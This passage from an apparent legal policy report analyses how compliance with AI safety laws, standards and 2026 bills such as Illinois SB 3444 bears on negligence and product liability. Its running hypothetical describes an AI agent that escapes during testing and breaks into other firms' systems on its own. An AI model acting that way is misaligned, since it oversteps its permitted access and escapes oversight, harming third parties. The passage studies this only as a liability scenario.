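Vagueness is a larger obstacle. In an opinion published on NMOneSource, the New Mexico Supreme Court held that negligence per se requires a specific statutory duty. If a statute defines a duty only in general terms, jurors must decide what was reasonable, as in an ordinary negligence case. A duty to comply with a policy is only as specific as the policy. A promise to take "appropriate measures" would be too vague, but a promise to commission an outside review before every test of a new agent might be specific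 enough.

The purpose of negligence per se is to keep juries from overriding a legislature's judgment about safety, which also fits poorly here because the company wrote the rule and can rewrite it. The legislature itself decided that developers should keep their published promises. On Geistfeld's approach, that decision bears only weakly on whether a given precaution was necessary. New York's highest court held in *Elliott v. City of New York* (2001) that violating a city ordinance is only evidence of negligence, while violating a state statute that imposes a specific duty is negligence per se. A company's policy is even further removed from the legislature than a city ordinance.

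Even if the plaintiff succeeded, that would not always settle the question of breach. California's Evidence Code presumes negligence from a violation, but the defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a prudent person trying to obey the law would have done. Most courts will probably treat a broken policy as evidence of negligence, as they did before. The statutory duty still helps the plaintiff, because the developer can no longer describe its policy to the jury as a purely voluntary aspiration.

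### The European presumption of conformity

Developers sometimes hope for more protection in Europe, where the AI Act creates a presumption based on harmonized standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Under Article 40, which Hurwitz and Lu quote, high-risk systems and general-purpose models that conform to these standards "shall be presumed to be in conformity" with the act's requirements, as far as the standards cover them.

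The presumption helps a company in its dealings with regulators, but it does not establish that the company took reasonable care toward someone its system injured. Other law governs that question. California and New York have similar but narrower provisions. A developer that reports incidents under a federal rule the state has approved is treated as meeting the state's reporting duty, but this has no effect on a negligence suit.

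Europe's revised Product Liability Directive resembles the American rules. It covers software and applies to products marketed after December 9, 2026. Courts must presume a defect if the product violated a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm. Compliance is a defense only if the legal requirement itself caused the defect.

### Should compliance be a shield?

A legislature could change the American rule and make compliance a full defense, or shield, against the claim. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) accept that legislatures are entitled to do this but urge caution. Most premises of the argument for a shield are more convincing for medical devices than for AI.

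One argument for letting compliance protect a developer is that regulators know more than jurors. AI Frontiers warns that judges without deep technical expertise could shape AI development in ways they did not intend. van der Merwe and colleagues concede that courts may lack expertise, and add that they cannot fully rely on expert witnesses because many leading researchers have close ties to the companies. But a regulator's expertise matters only if the regulator has used it. The FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours reviewing each application of the kind at issue in *Riegel*. California and New York collect reports about frontier models but do not approve them.

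Developers also know more about their models than any regulator does. The Supreme Court said the same of drug companies in *Wyeth*, noting that the FDA had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs. A compliance shield would protect a developer most where the regulator had missed a danger the developer knew about, unless the legislature made full disclosure a condition.

Supporters also argue that regulators have already weighed costs against benefits, while jurors see only the person who was hurt. The Court relied on this argument in *Riegel*, noting that the patients a device has helped are not represented at trial. However, a legislature that sets a minimum has usually not decided that further precautions would cost too much. A legislature that only requires disclosure has decided even less about precautions. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends transparency as the right starting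 point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

The content of a law may also reflect bargaining as much as deliberation. According to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025), California's law lost liability provisions and became weaker after the technology industry lobbied against it. The remaining rules may still be good, but the lobbying is a reason not to assume that they require every precaution worth taking. Van der Merwe and colleagues think many courts in different states are harder for an industry to influence than one agency, though they note that companies can influence tort law too.

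The economic argument is that regulation and liability together may deter useful products. AI benefits many people who never pay the developer, so a company that must pay for all the harm it causes may produce too little of a valuable product. This risk is greatest under strict liability. Ramakrishnan defends negligence partly because it gives more weight to the benefits a risky activity brings to others.

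A shield would also weaken developers' incentive to take worthwhile precautions that the law doesn't require. If compliance alone had protected the hypothetical developer from liability, the developer would have saved $3 million by leaving out the extra isolation, and others would have borne $6 million in additional expected losses. Van der Merwe and colleagues fear that even a conditional shield would discourage companies from going beyond the rules, and so keep safety practices from improving while people still understand little about AI safety.

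The best argument for some kind of protection is probably that companies also want certainty. A developer sells the same model everywhere, while fifty states have their own tort law and juries decide case by case after the event. AI Frontiers calls on Congress to set uniform rules for this reason. But fixed rules go out of date, and *Reavis* shows that a product can meet a federal standard that jurors reasonably consider inadequate. A shield tied to a vague requirement would not provide much certainty, because the parties would go to trial over whether the developer had complied.

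Tort law is still not a good substitute for regulation. Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation if they had to pick one, since victims may be unable to trace an injury to a particular model, and no company can pay for a catastrophe whose cost exceeds its assets. Ramakrishnan adds that liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks, because their findings may later be used to prove negligence. He wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to check that developers investigate properly.

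Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest addressing this last problem with a narrower measure than a liability shield. A legislature could require developers to investigate and document their risks, and specify that doing so counts as evidence of care.

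## Safe harbors in AI laws and bills

A legislature can give compliance more legal effect by enacting a safe harbor, a statutory provision that reduces or removes liability for those who meet stated conditions. *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) describes immunity as a "carrot" for companies that accept outside audits and disclose their practices, and tort liability as the "stick." Among the measures below, the enacted defenses appear to apply only when the state sues, and only bills would protect against suits by injured people.

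| Measure and status | What the developer must do | Who checks | Claims affected | Effect | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (in force since January 2026) | Find its own violation by internal review while substantially following NIST or a similar framework | Attorney general, then a court | State actions under the act | Full defense | Not following the framework |
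| Colorado's 2024 AI Act (revision proposed in 2026) | Find and cure the violation, and follow NIST, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent | Attorney general, then a court | State actions under the act | Affirmative defense | Failing to cure or to follow the framework |
| California SB 813 (proposed in 2025) | Meet third-party standards | Outside bodies | Liability claims over AI | Shield | Falling short of the standards |
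| Illinois SB 3502 and SB 3590, Maryland HB 712, Vermont H 792 (2026 bills) | Test and audit in line with best practices, and file a data sheet | A court, if someone sues | Product liability | Safe harbor | Inadequate testing or no data sheet |
| Federal RISE Act (2025 bill) | Disclose technical information | A court, if someone sues | Claims over use by licensed professionals | Immunity | Recklessness or willful misconduct |
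| Illinois SB 3444 (stalled since May 2026) | Publish a safety protocol and a report, and follow the protocol before release | A court, if someone sues | All claims for "critical harms" | Immunity | Intent, recklessness or an unmet condition |

### Defenses against the state in Texas and Colorado

Section 552.105 of the Texas act sets civil penalties for violations, but a company that finds its own violation through an internal review can avoid the penalty if it substantially complies with NIST's guidance for generative AI or another recognized framework. Only the attorney general can seek these penalties, and the act creates no private right of action. The defense is therefore narrower than Fryc makes it sound by describing it as an affirmative defense for companies that comply with the NIST framework.

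On the most natural reading, the defense does not apply to private tort suits. A company sued by someone its system injured could still tell the jury that it followed NIST guidance, but the ordinary rule for voluntary standards would apply.

Colorado's 2024 act concerns discrimination by AI systems that help make important decisions about people. It required deployers, the companies that use such systems, to run a risk management program aligned with NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or a similar framework. It also gave companies an affirmative defense in suits by the attorney general if they found and cured a violation and otherwise followed such a framework. In 2026 the Colorado AI Policy Working Group proposed removing the references to outside standards. The change would matter little to a person suing for negligence, because the defense never covered private suits.

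Some bills elsewhere also do not settle which standards count. A Washington bill, HB 2157, would presume that a company obeys the statute if it follows NIST or ISO/IEC 42001. New York's S 1169 would let the attorney general designate other standards, but Fryc finds that most bills do not specify who decides which standards count. A company relying on a less familiar framework might not learn whether it qualified until a court ruled.

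### Bills that would protect developers in private suits

California's SB 813 would have shielded developers that met third-party standards, even if no law had adopted those standards, according to AI Frontiers. Its advantage over self-certification is that someone outside the company would check the work, but AI Frontiers warns that qualified independent auditors are scarce. Later in 2025 California instead enacted SB 53, which has no such shield.

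The Illinois, Maryland and Vermont bills combine product liability for AI systems with a safe harbor. To qualify, developers would have to test, evaluate and audit their systems in line with "industry best practices" and send the state attorney general a data sheet. According to Fryc, the data sheet would cover the system's intended uses, its training data, foreseeable risks and the steps taken against them, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make the system misbehave. Deployers would need only a risk management framework that incorporates outside standards.

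One Illinois bill, SB 3502, the *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026), would cover claims over defective design, inadequate instructions or warnings, and broken express warranties. A deployer that substantially changed the product would be liable as if it were the developer.

Filing a data sheet does not mean that a regulator has approved the system. In a lawsuit, the court would still have to decide whether the testing matched industry best practices, using much the same evidence as in a negligence case. But a developer that won on this point would defeat the product liability claim, whereas in a negligence case a jury could still find the whole industry too lax under *The T.J. Hooper*. If the developer lost, its own data sheet would record which risks it had foreseen and by what date.

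The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would cover fewer cases. PYMNTS reports that it would protect developers only when licensed professionals use their products, and that it would preempt state rules on liability for that use. Developers would have to disclose technical information about their systems. NBC News reports that the immunity would not cover recklessness or willful misconduct.

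The bill makes the most sense when a doctor or lawyer understands a tool's limits and can take responsibility for relying on it. When an agent acts alone, no professional stands between the developer and the victims, so the bill would not affect the hypothetical case. It will lapse in January 2027 unless the current Congress passes it.

### Illinois SB 3444

SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), offers the broadest protection of these bills, but only for the worst accidents. A developer that meets certain conditions "shall not be held liable for critical harms," defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage to property rights.

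A frontier model must also have caused or materially enabled the harm in one of two ways. Either someone created or used a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or the model, without meaningful human intervention, did something that would be a crime if a human did it. The bill applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations or at a computing cost above $100 million.

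The developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It must also have published a safety protocol, followed it before releasing the model, and published a transparency report at release. The protocol must summarize matters such as testing, risk thresholds, safeguards and cybersecurity, but the bill sets no minimum for any of them. Developers may redact trade secrets and sensitive information. They can skip both documents for a new model if they do not reasonably foresee it being materially different from one they have already evaluated.

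A protocol must explain how the developer will monitor a model that it deploys itself, but the bill protects a developer that followed its protocol "prior to the release". Read literally, the bill would let a developer keep its immunity even if it carelessly abandoned its monitoring a month after release.

The bill does not require anyone to check any of this before an accident. A developer that has a similar protocol can also qualify by agreeing to be bound by the European Union's requirements for general-purpose models, or by agreeing to give a federal agency access to its models for evaluation. The federal option does not require the models to do well in the evaluation. Developers that choose the federal option must file a certification with the Illinois Attorney General. A false certification would violate the act, but the bill sets no penalty.

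#### The hypothetical case under SB 3444

If the hypothetical developer's agent broke into other firms' systems by itself, its conduct would be a crime if a human did it, so the bill could shield the developer from liability for the $1.2 billion in losses even if a jury would have found it negligent. The injured firms would have to argue that the developer was reckless, meaning roughly that it consciously disregarded a serious and unjustified risk. An internal record showing that managers knew of the danger and accepted it would help the firms, but recklessness is much harder to prove than negligence.

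The developer could still fail to qualify. The agent escaped during testing, and an unreleased model may have no transparency report. Without a report, the developer would need to show that the model did not differ materially from one it had already evaluated. The firms could also argue that lost profits are not damage to property rights. If a court agreed and more than $200 million of the losses were lost profits, the total would fall below the threshold.

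If the decision not to pay for extra isolation had caused $800 million in losses, the bill would not apply. The $3 million precaution would have reduced the expected loss by $4 million (0.5% of $800 million), still more than its cost, so a jury could find the developer negligent and make it pay. The developer might owe $800 million for the smaller accident and nothing for the larger one. In a case near the threshold, the developer would try to prove that its agent did at least $1 billion in damage, and the victims would dispute this.

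#### Support and opposition

OpenAI backed the bill in April 2026. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) quotes a Wired report that the company had until then mostly opposed bills that would make AI developers liable. PPC Land (2026) reports that OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer testified that she wanted to avoid "a patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and thought state laws could help if they led toward a federal system. A spokesperson said the approach reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology.

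Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Anthropic supported a different Illinois bill, SB 3261, which would require public safety and child protection plans and make developers liable for certain injuries to children.

Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that SB 3444 set the bar "very low", because intent and recklessness are not the usual test for companies engaged in highly dangerous activities. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked with legislators on bills to increase developers' liability, objected that developers would get nearly total protection in return for a weak requirement. The bill's text supports these criticisms, since a developer could write an undemanding protocol, follow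 it until release and be immune from claims that it was careless.

OpenAI's argument for consistent rules does not rebut this charge, since states can adopt the same disclosure rules without removing liability. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to publish safety information that a liability shield might otherwise persuade them to disclose. Illinois's SB 3444 also treats compliance with another state's substantially similar framework as compliance with its own, so a company obeying California's law might gain immunity in Illinois without taking additional precautions.

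Nuclear liability law is another model for handling very large losses. PPC Land notes that nuclear operators are strictly liable for accidents and that the Price-Anderson Act led to industry-funded insurance pools, which paid about $71 million after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI suggested compulsory insurance for AI companies, which would give insurers a reason to estimate the risks. Weil cautioned that nuclear operators must also follow detailed safety regulations, and that experts do not yet agree on what the equivalent rules for AI would be.

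A Rhode Island bill, S0358, also compares a model's conduct with a human's, but to impose liability rather than limit it. According to AI Frontiers, developers would be liable for injuries to people who were not using the model if the same conduct by a human would be negligent or intentional. A court would presume that the model had the required state of mind unless the developer rebutted the presumption. A developer could be liable even if it took considerable care, so following a standard would not in itself be a defense.

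#### What happened to the bill

SB 3444's sponsor, Senator Bill Cunningham, said in April that the final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief. The advocacy group Secure AI reported that 90% of the Illinois residents it polled opposed exempting AI companies from liability, though the poll question did not describe the bill's conditions. The Senate returned the bill to its Assignments committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) status page, and BillTrack50 (2026) lists no later action.

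OpenAI's position changed as well. By mid-April it was telling reporters it wanted a consistent framework with penalties like those in California and New York, and it later turned to another Illinois bill, SB 315, which lawmakers passed. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* explains that most of SB 315 takes effect in January 2027 and its outside audit requirement begins in 2028. The bill creates no private right of action, but the audits could still matter in a negligence suit because they would give both sides evidence about the developer's practices that the developer did not write itself.

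### The turn toward liability in autumn 2026

The federal debate in late 2026 was more about how to hold developers liable than how to protect them. In August, Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) identified a central dispute over whether companies should be strictly liable for harm their agents cause or liable only if they failed to take reasonable precautions. That choice largely determines whether evidence of compliance would matter.

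Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed strict liability in a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, released on October 7 (Targeted News Service). The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. It would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*.

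Under such a rule, a developer could not defeat a claim for compensation by showing perfect compliance. The firms in the hypothetical case would have to show that the agent caused their losses, but not that the extra isolation was worth $3 million or would have stopped the escape. Compliance might still help the developer resist punitive damages, if the final text allowed them.

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy proposed a narrower bill that would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. A developer could defend itself by showing that its limits followed a recognized standard, and plaintiffs could reply that the standard was too weak. This test is close to ordinary negligence, but the bill would remove doubt about whether developers owe such a duty.

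The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would apply product liability law to AI systems. Private plaintiffs and the federal and state attorneys general could sue under it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* summary. PolicyRisk notes that the bill would treat violations of safety laws as defects, much as the Restatement on products liability does. Two more senators cosponsored the bill in March 2026, but it has not passed.

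The Trump administration also came to favor liability, without proposing a new liability statute. Earlier in the year, according to The Fulcrum, the White House had published a framework in which it opposed holding developers responsible when third parties misuse their tools and warned Congress against open-ended liability. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". The two positions are compatible if the administration distinguishes an agent that acts on its own from a person who misuses a model, but Bessent's statement covers much more than agents acting on their own.

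Relying on existing law would leave compliance as evidence for a jury to weigh. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents establish how careful AI companies must be or how to divide responsibility between a developer and its customers. Weil warned that an agent might do something that would be a crime for a human and that nobody would be liable under current law, which could happen if the developer had been careful.

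### Whether federal preemption would spare tort claims

The Great American AI Act, the House discussion draft from June 2026, has the clearest protection for tort claims. For three years, it would block state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026) explains that common-law remedies, including product liability claims, would survive. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026) reported that many observers thought the draft was unlikely to get out of committee.

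The House draft would also produce better evidence of care than the disclosure laws do. Large developers would have to hire federally licensed organizations to assess whether their safety frameworks reduced catastrophic risks to an acceptable level. A favorable assessment would give a jury an outside judgment on the safeguards themselves, and an unfavorable one would hurt the developer's defense if it had released the model anyway.

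Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March, would create a duty to prevent foreseeable harm. It would preempt some state AI rules but allow stronger state protections, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

The effect of the Senate negotiations among John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar is harder to predict. Stan reported in September that they had published no text. Their bill would require developers to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block unsafe models. If the government reviewed a model and allowed its release, the developer would probably cite that decision as evidence of care. The decision would bar a suit only if Congress preempted the claim, as it did for the medical device in *Riegel*.

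A federal law could also remove protection that a state had granted. SB 3444 would stop applying once federal law imposed overlapping requirements on frontier developers, as the House draft probably would. Developers would then lose their Illinois immunity but still face common-law claims, although *Geier* shows that a clause preserving such claims would not necessarily save all of them.
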